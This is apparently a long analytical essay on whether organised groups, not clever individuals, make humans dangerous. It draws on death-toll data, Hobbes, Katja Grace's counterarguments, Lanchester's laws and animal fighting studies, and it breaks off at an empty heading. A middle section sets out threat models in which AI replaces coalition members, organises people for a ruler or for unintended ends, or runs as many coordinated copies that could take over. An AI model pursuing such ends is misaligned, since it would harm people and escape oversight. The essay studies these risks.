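# Organised human groups as a source of danger, and how AI could change them

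## The argument that groups, not clever individuals, make humans dangerous

Armies, states and militias have done nearly all of the largest-scale killing in history. In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), some argue from this that one person, however clever, can do only limited harm, because killing millions takes many people working towards one end, with tools and knowledge that others left them. If they are right, a forecast of what dangerous AI could do has to cover the groups that AI systems might join, organise or form, as well as how intelligent any one system is.

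### Lone killers and organised killing

The deadliest people to have acted alone have killed up to a few hundred others. In February 2003 an unemployed former taxi driver set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, with two milk cartons of flammable liquid. The fire spread when a second train stopped at the station, and 192 people died, according to *Influence of subway train fire locations on the characteristics of smoke movement*. *Accident to the Airbus A320-211*, a report by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, found that in March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until he was alone in the cockpit, kept the door locked and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. He killed all 150 people on board, including himself, according to *Flying* magazine's *Germanwings Final Report Released*. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed about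 250 patients over most of his career, according to the Health Foundation's summary of the final conclusion of a public inquiry into his work from 1970 to 1998.

Organised groups kill far more people. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research project in Sweden, counts deaths in armed conflict around the world. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) reports that organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. About 76,500 more died in what UCDP calls one-sided violence, meaning armed attacks on civilians. The massacres that followed the fall of the Sudanese city of El Fasher to a paramilitary force raised that number the most. The yearly total varies widely. *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* gives 310,000 deaths for 2022 and 154,000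 for 2023, and Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) gives 187,000 for 2024. Even the lowest of these totals is about 800 times the toll at Daegu.

In Rwanda in 1994, hardliners in the government directed a campaign in which soldiers, police, militias and ordinary citizens killed more people than that in about a hundred days. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, estimates that they killed between 562,000 and 662,000 Tutsi. Other estimates run from 200,000 to more than a million, because nobody knows exactly how many Tutsi lived in the country beforehand or how many survived. Tutsi made up 8.42 per cent of the population in the 1991 census but 10.63 per cent in local records from 1987. Verpoorten trusts the local records more, since some Tutsi had reason to register as Hutu and the government had reason to report a low number. Using the higher share and growth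 of 2.5 per cent a year, Verpoorten calculates that there would have been about 812,000 Tutsi by July 1994, then subtracts 150,000 to 250,000 survivors. Human Rights Watch concluded that at least half a million people died. The Second World War killed more than fifty million people by most counts.

The deadliest organised killings have therefore taken at least thousands of times as many lives as the deadliest killings by individuals, and no plausible error in the figures closes that gap. But this comparison leaves out ordinary murders. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) cites a broader one that includes them, which found that genocide took more lives in the twentieth century than all murders, manslaughters and similar crimes combined. That seems to be better evidence, since it does not depend on a few extreme cases.

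The UCDP's data cannot show how much of the world's killing is done by groups, because its definitions exclude lone killers. Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook*, restricts one-sided violence to governments and formally organised groups that kill at least 25 civilians in a year. A man who burned down a crowded station by himself would not be counted, however many people died. War tolls result from armies fighting each other, so the deaths in Ukraine do not measure what either army could do to people unable to fight back.

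The comparison reverses when deaths are counted per participant. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues estimate that Rwandan courts found roughly 230,000 people guilty of violent offences in the genocide, which works out at two or three victims each, compared with 192 for one man at Daegu. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, warns against relying on such averages, because a soldier with grenades could kill ten people in one attack while many others who joined in killed nobody. Still, these numbers don't suggest that joining a group makes each member deadlier, though a group can add members and keep going for months.

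Organising also makes a group easier to detect, because a plot with many members gives the police more to find. Phillips (2015), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, compared terrorist attacks in fifteen developed countries between 1970 and 2010. Attacks by organisations were generally far more lethal than other attacks, but in the United States lone attackers were generally deadlier. Phillips's explanation is that American counterterrorism is strong enough to make organised terrorism hard to carry out. A group therefore benefits from its numbers only if it survives long enough to use them, and survival is a much smaller worry for a state than for a terrorist cell.

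Acting alone is also a matter of degree. In July 2016, a driver alone in a truck killed 86 people in Nice, in what DW (2025) lists as the deadliest attack of its kind. A French court later convicted eight other people over the attack, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The Germanwings co-pilot had no accomplices, but he used an aircraft that thousands of people had designed, built and maintained. Its cockpit door, which engineers had strengthened to keep out hijackers, kept out everyone who might have stopped him.

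The death tolls do not show what a brilliant individual could do, which is the question that matters most for this argument. The co-pilot was suffering from a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, and the Daegu arsonist had no special skill. Very few highly capable people have ever set out alone to kill as many others as they could, so the record provides little evidence about whether one might succeed.

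### Coalition, shared alignment and AI alignment

From here on, *coalition* means a set of people, AI systems or both that coordinate their actions towards one end, whether by agreement, for pay, out of fear or under command. Examples include an army, a drug cartel, a weapons laboratory and a group of village men running a roadblock together. The term is broader than the UCDP's "formally organized group", which must have announced a name for itself.

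*Shared alignment* is the degree to which the members of a coalition act towards the same end, whatever their private reasons. Shared belief is only one reason people act together. In Rwanda, as Straus notes, the attackers also killed Hutu civilians who refused to take part. A man who joined an attack because he feared for his life still added to its numbers. A coalition with many such men could have high shared alignment during an attack and lose it quickly once they were no longer threatened.

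*AI alignment*, as distinct from a coalition's shared alignment, is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend. A *misaligned AI* pursues ends its designers and users did not intend. More AI alignment does not always mean less danger. A system that faithfully carries out a murderous ruler's orders has high AI alignment, at least towards that user, and it raises the shared alignment of the ruler's coalition because it obeys.

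### The argument and its sources

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human power over the world comes mostly from coordination and inherited knowledge, and much less from the intelligence of any one person.
2. The greatest harms need many participants.
3. Therefore a threat model, meaning an account of who could do what harm and by what means, should cover what someone or something could organise, and not only how intelligent a single mind is.

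Thomas Hobbes made part of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He begins chapter 13 by arguing that nature has made people roughly equal, since even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or "by confederacy with others, that are in the same danger with himselfe". Individual strength therefore gives nobody lasting safety. Whoever plants and builds on good land must expect others to come "with forces united" to take it, along with his life or liberty, and the invader then faces the same danger from the next group. Hobbes concludes that people without a common government live in a war of every man against every man.

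On its own, the passage only partly supports the argument. One person can carry out a secret plot, so Hobbes leaves room for the dangerous individual, and the victim in his example is one strong man rather than a population. An earlier chapter of the same book supports the argument better. There Hobbes counts as power any quality that makes many people love or fear a man, since it wins him their help and service, and he holds that the greatest human power combines the powers of most men. Sandra Field argues in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* that Hobbes had changed his mind. He started from the common-sense view that a person's power consists of natural faculties such as strength and wit, and later came to treat it as a capacity that depends on a person's place among others. On the later view, one can hardly say how dangerous an individual is apart from everybody else.

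Hobbes's argument assumes that people are roughly equal, which need not be true of machines. He thinks people differ too little for anyone to be safe from the rest. They differ even less in mind than in body, in his view, because practical judgement is only experience, "which equall time, equally bestowes on all men" who apply themselves to the same things. But an AI system can take in far more text in a month than a person reads in a lifetime, and many copies of it can work at once, so it can gain far more experience than a person in the same time. We cannot tell from chapter 13 of *Leviathan* whether weaker people acting together could still overcome something that much stronger.

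The modern source for this argument is *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. The paper lists gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence, including one headed "Human success isn't from individual intelligence". Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage took a great deal of intelligence, but nearly all of it came from Alice and everyone since who found something out and passed it on. Bob also lives among far more people who can work together, helped by banks and instant messaging, whereas Alice might have had an occasional meeting of several tribes.

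Grace draws two consequences for AI. The first is that a machine only as clever as a person should not, for that reason alone, do much better than Alice. To have the power of a modern genius, it needs what the modern genius has, including access to the common stock of knowledge and a place in society, with a job, an income, legal rights and people who listen. Humans can withhold much of that. The second concerns systems somewhat cleverer than any human. Each person adds almost nothing to a whole society's technology, so a mind twice as good still adds very little. It can buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, but it does not get technology twice as good. Grace uses the Manhattan Project to make the same point about weapons.

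The historical part of the argument is hard to dispute, since Stone Age people were not stupid and our lives differ from theirs mostly because of what has accumulated since. However, the example of Alice and Bob is about comfort, while the argument depends on a claim about power and harm. Grace does say that modern geniuses live more or less like everyone else, and that power within a society varies enormously with a person's position, so that being president matters far more than being clever. This is plausible, but Grace offers it as an observation, without measuring it. Grace also admits to not having read the book usually cited for the underlying theory of human success and to not knowing how controversial the theory is.

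The claim that the greatest harms need many participants is safest as a description of the past, because what has happened does not show what must happen. The claim seems right for Rwanda, where the economist Thorsten Rogall holds that so many people could die in a hundred days only because so many others took part. But "participant" can mean someone who willingly joins in the killing or someone whose earlier work made it possible. In the Germanwings crash, thousands of people had contributed to the aircraft, but only one was a willing killer. As tools improve, the number of willing people needed for a given harm can fall even while the number of people who contribute to the tools grows.

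### The claim that smarter machines would simply win

Grace rejects the claim that humans came to dominate other species because they are more intelligent. Introductions to AI risk often start with this claim, Grace reports, and conclude that if humans build something more intelligent still, it will come to dominate them. On Grace's account, people without their culture are much like other animals, and intelligence does not reliably give even one species control over another. Elephants, for example, are more intelligent than gnats but do not control them.

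There is a good case that individual intelligence matters too. Ants, wolves and chimpanzees also live in groups, but none of them has built a city or a bomb. Something about individual human minds, perhaps the ability to learn accurately from others or to use language, allows human groups to accumulate knowledge in a way that other animal groups cannot. If a difference in individual minds made that possible, a further difference might make other things possible. The two explanations of human success then fit together, because humans succeeded through groups that a certain kind of intelligence had made powerful.

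Grace concedes much of this. AI systems are probably better than people at drawing on humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another, so they may be in a stronger position than a simple comparison of intelligence suggests. Grace guesses that the mistake about where human power comes from could make little difference to the conclusion. Also, in some fields results depend on the best single mind and hardly at all on how many people work on a problem. If no human can solve a mathematical problem of a certain difficulty, human society cannot solve it either, and a machine only slightly better than the best mathematician would surpass everyone at once.

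The remaining dispute is therefore narrower than whether a smarter machine could beat humanity. Grace doubts that a small number of somewhat superhuman systems would rapidly take over or destroy the world, but explicitly leaves open what a large number of them might do together. The argument from coalitions gives little reason for doubt to someone who expects a single system to become vastly more capable than all of human society, quickly and by its own efforts. A system less capable than that would need help with many tasks to do great harm, and the practical question is who or what would provide it.

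### Three ways in which AI may enter

AI systems can replace members of a coalition, which reduces the number of people whose cooperation its leader needs. A ruler who wants to bombard a city, for example, needs people to fly aircraft, aim weapons, deliver supplies and keep order at home, and any of them might refuse, desert or reveal the plan. Replacing them with machines is dangerous even if the machines have no goals of their own. Grace expects the proceeds of AI labour to go to the systems' owners, and if they do, the power will go to the owners too.

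An AI system can also organise people, coordinating the actions that they carry out. Hobbes lists eloquence among the forms of power, because it looks like wisdom and people hand their affairs to those they think wise. An AI system has that form of power if it can talk to millions of people at once, find the ones who are willing and tell each of them what to do. It doesn't need a body or an army of its own, whether it acts for a human leader or for ends that nobody gave it.

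Finally, AI systems can themselves be the coalition. The line between one mind and a group is less clear for software than for people, because a developer can run a single system as thousands of copies, each with the same training and possibly the same aims. If those copies act towards one end, the system is both a single clever mind and a large coalition, and the argument's contrast between the two is no longer a reason to think it safe.

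## Why many fighters acting together beat stronger individuals

Hobbes argued that a weak man with helpers could kill a strong one, but he did not work out how many helpers he would need. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and, independently, M. Osipov in Russia found ways to calculate how an army's strength depends on its numbers. Lanchester's equations, which he published in 1916, cover two cases. If fighters can only fight one on one, a group's strength grows in proportion to its numbers. If several can attack the same opponent at once, it grows with the square of its numbers, so a group with twice as many fighters is four times as strong.

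### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose two sides fight until one has nobody left. Let A and B be the numbers still fighting on each side, and let a and b be the effectiveness of one fighter on each side, meaning how fast that fighter kills opponents. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) derives both laws from the rate at which each side loses people.

In a narrow pass, each fighter at the front faces one opponent and the rest wait behind. Call the number of duels in progress L. It is the same for both sides, because every duel has one fighter from each:

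dA/dt = −bL and dB/dt = −aL

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A changes, and the minus sign means the numbers fall. Dividing one equation by the other removes L, so side A loses b fighters for every a that side B loses, however many duels are going on. The quantity aA − bB therefore stays the same throughout the fight, and the side that starts with the larger product of effectiveness and numbers wins. Under this linear law, doubling the number of fighters helps exactly as much as doubling their effectiveness.

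On open ground with rifles, nobody has to wait. Every fighter can pick a target, so each side's losses depend on how many opponents are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes both right-hand sides −abAB. The left-hand sides are therefore equal, so aA² and bB² always fall at the same rate and aA² − bB² stays constant. Under this *square law*, side A wins if aA² is larger than bB² at the start. The number of fighters is squared because each extra fighter adds a gun and also gives the other side one more target to spread its fire over.

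The square law makes it very hard for skill to compensate for small numbers. If side A has twice as many fighters as side B, then aA² equals 4aB², and B can match A only if b is four times a. A side with a third of the numbers needs nine times the effectiveness. Johnson and MacKay compare a side whose fighters are 30 per cent better with a side that has 20 per cent more fighters. The better fighters win a series of duels, since 1.3 is more than 1.2, but they lose in the open, since 1.2 squared is 1.44, which is more than 1.3.

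Taken literally, the equations imply that one fighter would have to be ten thousand times as effective as each of a hundred opponents to hold them off in the open. They are not reliable for a single person, because they treat the number of fighters on each side as shrinking smoothly. But they show why someone several times as strong or skilled as everyone else could still lose to a fairly small group.

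### The same hundred fighters, together and apart

If a hundred fighters meet fifty equally effective fighters in the open, a and b are both 1. The difference between the squares of their numbers is 10,000 − 2,500 = 7,500, and it stays at 7,500 until the fifty are dead. The larger side then has √7,500, or about 87, survivors. It has lost about thirteen fighters, compared with the fifty it would have lost in one-to-one fighting.

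If the same hundred attackers arrive in five groups of 20, and each group fights to the death before the next appears, all hundred die and nearly half of the 50 defenders survive. Each group reduces the square of the number of defenders by 20², or 400, so the square falls from 2,500 to 2,100, 1,700, 1,300, 900 and finally 500. The number of defenders therefore falls from 50 to about 46, 41, 36, 30 and finally 22.

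Only the attackers' arrival times have changed. They have the same weapons and skill, and all of them want to win, so their shared alignment is as high as before, but they are not coordinated in time. A force that splits into equal parts and sends them to fight one after another divides its strength by the number of parts. With four groups of 25, the two sides in this example would wipe each other out. In one-to-one fighting, the split would make no difference, and the hundred would win with 50 survivors either way.

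Commanders have long tried to split enemy forces and fight the parts separately. At Trafalgar in 1805, the British admiral Horatio Nelson had fewer ships than his opponents. He sent two columns at the centre of their line and cut it in two, so that his ships could attack one part two against one while the rest of the enemy fleet lay downwind. Lanchester thought that Nelson must have had a rule of thumb equivalent to the square law. In Johnson and MacKay's calculation, a hundred fighters who meet an equal force one half at a time finish with 71 survivors.

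The laws also give each attacker's risk of dying. Suppose one side outnumbers an equally skilled enemy by three to one and fights until the enemy is dead. A soldier on the larger side has a 1 in 3 chance of dying under the linear law, but only about 1 in 18 under the square law. For a side that outnumbers its enemy by k to one, the risk is 1/k under the linear law and 1 − √(1 − 1/k²) under the square law. People who can gang up on a few victims therefore need much less courage than people who have to fight them one at a time, and a leader can get them to join in with less pressure.

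Two fights on the American plains show how much terrain can matter. In 1866 the Sioux leader Crazy Horse and two thousand warriors surrounded 81 cavalrymen and killed all of them. In August 1867 he led a thousand warriors against a Wyoming outpost defended by 26 soldiers and a few armed civilians behind a corral of wagons. His men charged up a narrow ravine, where those in front blocked the aim of everyone behind, while several soldiers could fire at each warrior who reached the top. After several hours the Sioux withdrew. The soldiers also had new breech-loading rifles and several thousand rounds of ammunition, so the ravine was not the only difference between the fights.

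### Why close fighting rewards numbers less

Lanchester was modelling fights with guns. A rifle can't stop an incoming bullet, so in his equations good soldiers protect their own side only by killing the enemy sooner. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, argue that this is wrong for animals, and for people fighting hand to hand. An animal strong enough to injure its opponents is usually also better at fending them off. Space also limits the advantage of numbers, because a second attacker may help a great deal but a tenth may not be able to reach the victim. Johnson and MacKay suggest that unarmed fighters reach this limit at about three or four against one.

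Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons therefore treat the two laws as special cases of a general rule, in which a group's strength is its members' effectiveness raised to one power, λ, times their number raised to another, θ. The square law has λ = 1 and θ = 2, and the linear law has both equal to 1. But if a fighter's strength protects the fighter as much as it harms opponents, λ is 2, and if deaths depend equally on the size of both groups, θ is 1. When both conditions hold, only effectiveness is squared, so a side with half the numbers would need only about 1.4 times the effectiveness to match its opponent, compared with four times under the square law.

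The mathematics alone cannot show whether many weak fighters beat a few strong ones, because that depends on how they fight, which has to be measured. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons propose measuring this in ants, because researchers can choose fighters of a given size, set them against each other in different ratios and count the dead. The right value of θ is the one that makes the results agree across all the ratios.

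### Evidence from chimpanzees and ants

Adult male chimpanzees behave as if numbers matter a great deal. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on conflicts between groups, describes experiments in which researchers hid loudspeakers in the forest and played the pant hoot, a long-distance call, of a single male from another group. Parties with at least three adult males called back loudly and approached the speaker together. Smaller parties did not approach, and in one set of experiments they stayed silent.

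In *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002) built a model from the square law and found that it predicted when chimpanzees in such experiments were willing to enter a contest. The model also predicts that, when each side has several individuals, chimpanzees should join in only if they outnumber their rivals by 1.5 to 1. Later accounts often treat this prediction as an observation. Lemoine and colleagues argue that the three-male threshold supports the ratio, but two males stayed away from a single intruder even though they outnumbered him two to one. The experiments are good evidence that chimpanzees compare numbers before they fight, but much weaker evidence for the exact ratio.

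Field observations of chimpanzees also show the advantage of numbers. Wilson, Kahlenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Ecological and social factors affect the occurrence and outcomes of intergroup encounters*, analysed 15 years of records from the Kanyawara chimpanzees in Uganda and found that whether the chimpanzees escalated an encounter depended mainly on their numerical strength. When two groups of similar size meet, chimpanzees scream and charge but rarely injure each other. They kill when several of them find a lone stranger, whom one attacker can hold down while the others bite and hit. Even so, outnumbering neighbours does not always lead to killing. Lemoine and colleagues report that the chimpanzees of the Taï forest in Ivory Coast have consistently killed few neighbours, even when their groups were larger than they are now.

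A chimpanzee group can also drive off a much stronger animal. A silverback (a mature male gorilla) weighs about three times as much as a male chimpanzee. In February 2019, in Loango National Park in Gabon, a party of 18 chimpanzees met a silverback with three females and an infant. The silverback charged and knocked an adolescent chimpanzee into the air. About nine males and at least one female then surrounded him, jumping on him and hitting him until he retreated about 30 metres with the rest of his group. The chimpanzees were left with the infant, which died. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes this attack and a second one that December, in which 27 chimpanzees met seven gorillas and the silverback fled within minutes. Another infant died. These are only two cases, and nine earlier meetings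 between the same chimpanzees and gorillas had been peaceful. In both attacks, the chimpanzees drove the silverback off without killing an adult gorilla, by making it too dangerous for him to keep fighting.

*Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023) tested Lanchester's contrast between open and confined fighting, first with simulated battles in a video game and then with real ants. The researchers set small armies of Australian meat ants against large armies of Argentine ants, a smaller species that has invaded the meat ants' range. The meat ants did better on complex ground than on simple ground. In *Ant wars*, published by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, researcher Samuel Lymbery explains that a large army has trouble surrounding its opponents in tunnels, alleyways or difficult terrain. The result supports Lanchester's idea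 that the advantage of numbers depends on terrain. It is weaker evidence that an army's strength in the open grows with exactly the square of its numbers, since several other exponents would also favour the larger army there.

Plowes and Adams (2005), in *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law*, counted deaths in fire ant battles and found that a group's strength grew roughly in proportion to its size, not to the square of its size as the law predicts. This would be expected if ants grapple at close quarters and each extra attacker adds less than the one before. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, found that both the size of the fighting group and its members' experience affect which group of banded mongooses wins.

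Across these animals, larger groups usually have the advantage, but the advantage follows the square law only in some conditions. The argument about coalitions still holds where the linear law applies, because a large enough group can still beat any given individual, although it needs more members and loses more of them than under the square law.

### Killing the strongest by plan

Lanchester's equations describe fights in which both sides hit back, and people often avoid those. In July 1771 the English explorer Samuel Hearne was travelling through northern Canada with a party of Dene when their scouts found an Inuit camp of five tents. Hearne had thought his companions an "undisciplined rabble", but he now watched them give one another whatever they lacked and follow their leader without argument. They crept towards the camp through swamps and behind rocks, waited until about one in the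 morning and killed everyone in it as they slept or just after they woke. No Dene died. Surprise kept b, the rate at which each defender killed attackers, close to zero, so it made no difference how well the Inuit would have fought awake.

Johnson and MacKay think that raids like this were the deadliest kind of fighting for most of human evolution. A large group that expects an attack can stand shoulder to shoulder or back to back and force its enemy into something like one-to-one fighting, but one person facing three attackers can't do this. Johnson and MacKay also suggest that natural selection gave people an instinctive sense of the square law, though this is more speculative.

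A group can use the same method on its own members. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) argues that only humans can do this reliably. In targeted conspiratorial killing, members of a group agree on a victim, make a plan and carry it out when the victim cannot fight back. Hunter-gatherers have often chosen one man, typically a relative of the victim, to do the killing by ambush. In other cases the whole group attacks, or one man kills someone everybody dislikes and the others approve afterwards. The group's agreement also protects the killer, who might otherwise look like a danger to everyone and become the next victim.

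Wrangham thinks language makes this possible. Chimpanzees can raid a neighbouring group without discussion because every stranger is a target and everyone knows which side they are on. To kill a member of their own group, they would first have to agree on the victim and on who would take part, and they cannot share such a plan. Wrangham examined 13 severe attacks by chimpanzees on males of their own group, using cases collected by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Few showed any sign of planning. In four of the five attacks that observers saw from the beginning, the victim had walked up to the attackers. The alpha male, who dominates the others, was an attacker in six cases and a victim in three.

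The best example of a successful revolt among these cases involved little planning. Pimu, the alpha male of a group in Tanzania, bit a rival who was grooming with him, and the two fought noisily. A few minutes later, four other males arrived and attacked Pimu, who was already wounded. He died, and the male who had led the attack, also a bully, became the new alpha.

Boehm proposed that at some point in the last several hundred thousand years, alliances of bullied men began to kill unusually aggressive alpha males. An alliance that could safely kill the strongest man in the group could kill anyone else too, so bullying became dangerous, and then so did being persistently selfish or troublesome. Fear of such punishment gave people a strong reason to cooperate. Boehm called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the weaker members together dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.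 Large societies do have leaders, but Wrangham points out that they are not alphas of the chimpanzee kind, because their power comes from the strength of their coalitions and does not depend on their being able to win a fight.

Wrangham concedes three weaknesses in Boehm's hypothesis:

- Theorists have not worked out when subordinates would gain by killing an alpha. Some alphas help the group, for example by contributing more than others to joint efforts, and their followers might be worse off without them. Wrangham assumes that subordinates always gain if they can kill a selfish alpha cheaply and without warning, but nobody seems to have modelled this formally.
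- Nobody knows how often people in the distant past executed members of their own groups, or whom they chose. This makes the hypothesis hard to test.
- Chimpanzees also kill members of their own groups but have not become less domineering as a result. The hypothesis has to explain why killing changed one species and not the other.

Wrangham's answer to the last of these is planning through language. Weapons seem less likely, because people had good spears by 400,000 years ago and no clearly better weapon appeared around the time humans began to change. Direct evidence is lacking, so Wrangham turns to fossils. From about 315,000 years ago, human faces became shorter, molars smaller and bodies lighter, much as they do in domesticated animals. Wrangham takes this as a sign that evolution was acting against hot-tempered aggression. Other researchers have explained each of these changes separately,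 and a comparison of skull injuries found them about as common in early modern humans as in Neanderthals.

If language made these killings possible, it must have become sophisticated before humans grew tamer. Wrangham also admits that no one has explained why that happened in our ancestors and not in the Neanderthals. Some researchers think that tameness came first. Others think that groups controlled bullies mainly by shunning them. Wrangham doubts that shunning works without a threat of killing behind it, but he has no direct proof.

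The hypothesis is a plausible but unproven account of human origins. The point about coalitions does not depend on it, because anthropologists have recorded planned killings in many small societies. These killings show that people can remove a stronger individual even if they could never beat him in a fight.

### How well numbers predict victory in war

The laws fit real battles less well. Johnson and MacKay call the evidence for the square law in battle outcomes "scant". An early study supported it, but later work on land and air battles more often found something close to the linear law. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons report that human battle data generally do not support the square law, even where concentrated attacks were possible. Some analysts compromise by raising numbers to the power of 1.5, which means that a side with half as many fighters would need each one to be about 2.8 times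 as effective to match its opponent.

One reason is that an outnumbered army can dig in, retreat to a pass or a town, or otherwise keep most of the enemy from firing at once. Soldiers under fire also take cover and shoot badly. Johnson and MacKay cite a study of troops training with automatic weapons, in which a force could end up taking hits in proportion to its own numbers and not the enemy's, because more men meant more targets.

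The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz concluded from past battles that even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an army twice the size of his own. Robert Helmbold, an American military analyst who studied battles since 1600, came to nearly the opposite view. For each battle, he divided the share of its force that the attacker lost by the share that the defender lost. The defender's advantage is roughly the square root of the result. If 12,000 attackers lose 525 men (4.4 per cent) and 15,000 defenders lose 360 (2.4 per cent), the defender's advantage is 1.35. The defender's chance of winning rises steadily with this number. Helmbold concluded that the ratio of the two forces is an unreliable predictor of victory, because the chance of winning depends on the advantage instead.

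This is a serious problem for forecasting battles by counting soldiers. But it reveals little about what decides battles, because Helmbold's measure uses losses, which nobody knows until the fighting is over. Commanders also choose their battles. A general with few men usually attacks only if he has another advantage, such as surprise or better troops, so the smaller armies in the records would win more often than their size suggests even if numbers mattered a great deal.

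The worked battle gives another reason. The hundred outnumbered the fifty by two to one both times, but they won easily when they arrived together and all died when they came in groups. Someone who recorded only the total forces would find that the ratio didn't predict the winner, even though every clash followed the square law exactly. The outcome depends on how many fighters a side can bring to bear at one place and time, and armies differ enormously in their ability to do that.

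Training and organisation can count for more than headcount, largely because they decide how many of an army's soldiers actually fight. They also make each soldier more effective. Johnson and MacKay note that in modern war one side's soldiers can be orders of magnitude more effective than the other's, mostly because of weapons. Even under the square law, a force whose soldiers are ten times as effective beats an enemy three times its size, because three times the numbers gives only nine times the strength. At Thermopylae in 480 BC, a few hundred Spartans held a narrow pass for three days against tens of thousands of Persians. They were far better trained, and the pass let them fight a few opponents at a time. They lost after a traitor showed the Persians a path around it.

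The evidence from war only partly supports the idea that many fighters beat fewer, stronger ones, because a crowd with no plan can lose to a much smaller group that has one. But the smaller group still relies on people training and organising together, so these cases do not suggest that a gifted individual could have won alone.

Some weapons break the link between numbers and strength. The square law assumes that each fighter can kill only one opponent at a time, so it fails for machine guns, unguided artillery and nuclear weapons. Against those, gathering more people in one place can just mean that more of them die at once. A handful of people can then defeat a very large number, if someone has supplied them with the weapon.

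## How groups make weapons that no member could make

Almost nobody could make a machine gun starting from ore, let alone a nuclear bomb. Groups make such things by dividing the work into parts that individuals can do, and by using what earlier people found out. A connected population builds up and passes on more knowledge than any member could hold or invent, and this shared stock is called its *collective brain*. The smallest group that could make a weapon depends partly on how much the weapon relies on divided labour and how much on accumulated knowledge.

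### Splitting the work and inheriting the answers

Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) describes a small pin factory where ten men divided about eighteen operations among themselves, such as drawing the wire, cutting it and fitting the heads. None of them needed to know how to make a whole pin. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, while Smith doubted that an untrained man working alone could make twenty. Someone who repeats one operation gets quicker at it, loses no time changing tools and may think of a machine to do it.

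Some tasks can't be divided among a group's members. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chimpanzee cracking a nut between stones, which takes such precise handling that several animals can't easily do it together. Even when a task can be divided, members have to keep each other informed, and the time this takes can grow quickly as the group gets larger. Ten people who all need to talk to one another form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Large organisations limit this by using managers and departments, so that most members deal with only a few others.

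Pilgrim and colleagues note that a group can keep information indefinitely, beyond any member's lifetime, if its members copy it from one another. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* that inventions emerge from this social learning, although people usually credit a talented few. In support, Muthukrishna (2026) points out in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business* that Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus separately, and that Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection a year before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. These cases are good evidence that no particular genius was indispensable, but weaker evidence that genius didn't matter, because all four men were exceptional.

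### How many people a skill needs

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of how large a population has to be to keep a difficult skill. Suppose that learners copy the most skilled person of the previous generation a fraction p of the time, and otherwise copy a parent. Most copies of the best person fall short by about α. But they vary, by an amount β, and now and then a learner does better than the original. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, give the change in average skill per generation as

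Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

where N is the number of people who can learn from one another and ln N is its natural logarithm. Skill grows only if the bracket is positive, which requires N to be larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 620 people. If α is eight times β, it is about 1,670. A slightly harder skill therefore needs a much larger population, and a population that shrinks below the threshold loses the skill a little at a time, even though nobody in it has become less intelligent.

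Some archaeologists believe that Tasmanians' technology became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich used the model to explain this change.

### Toolkits on Pacific islands

Islands are a good place to test this idea because it is easier to tell who was in contact with whom. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools that ten Pacific societies used around the time Europeans arrived, counting both the tools and the working parts in each. Ridley, in *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*, explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16.

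Societies with more people had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds. Hawaii's tools also had about twice as many parts on average. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only five or six times as many kinds of tool. If those two societies were typical, doubling a population would increase its kinds of tool by only about a quarter, far less than doubling an army increases its strength under the square law.

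Contact with other islands also seems to matter. Yap, which traded widely, had 43 tools, while the remote Santa Cruz group had 24 with almost as many people. But the Trobriand Islands had only 19 tools, despite having about 8,000 people and plenty of contact. The sample includes only ten societies, so one or two such exceptions matter a lot, and the finding is suggestive at best.

### Laboratory groups

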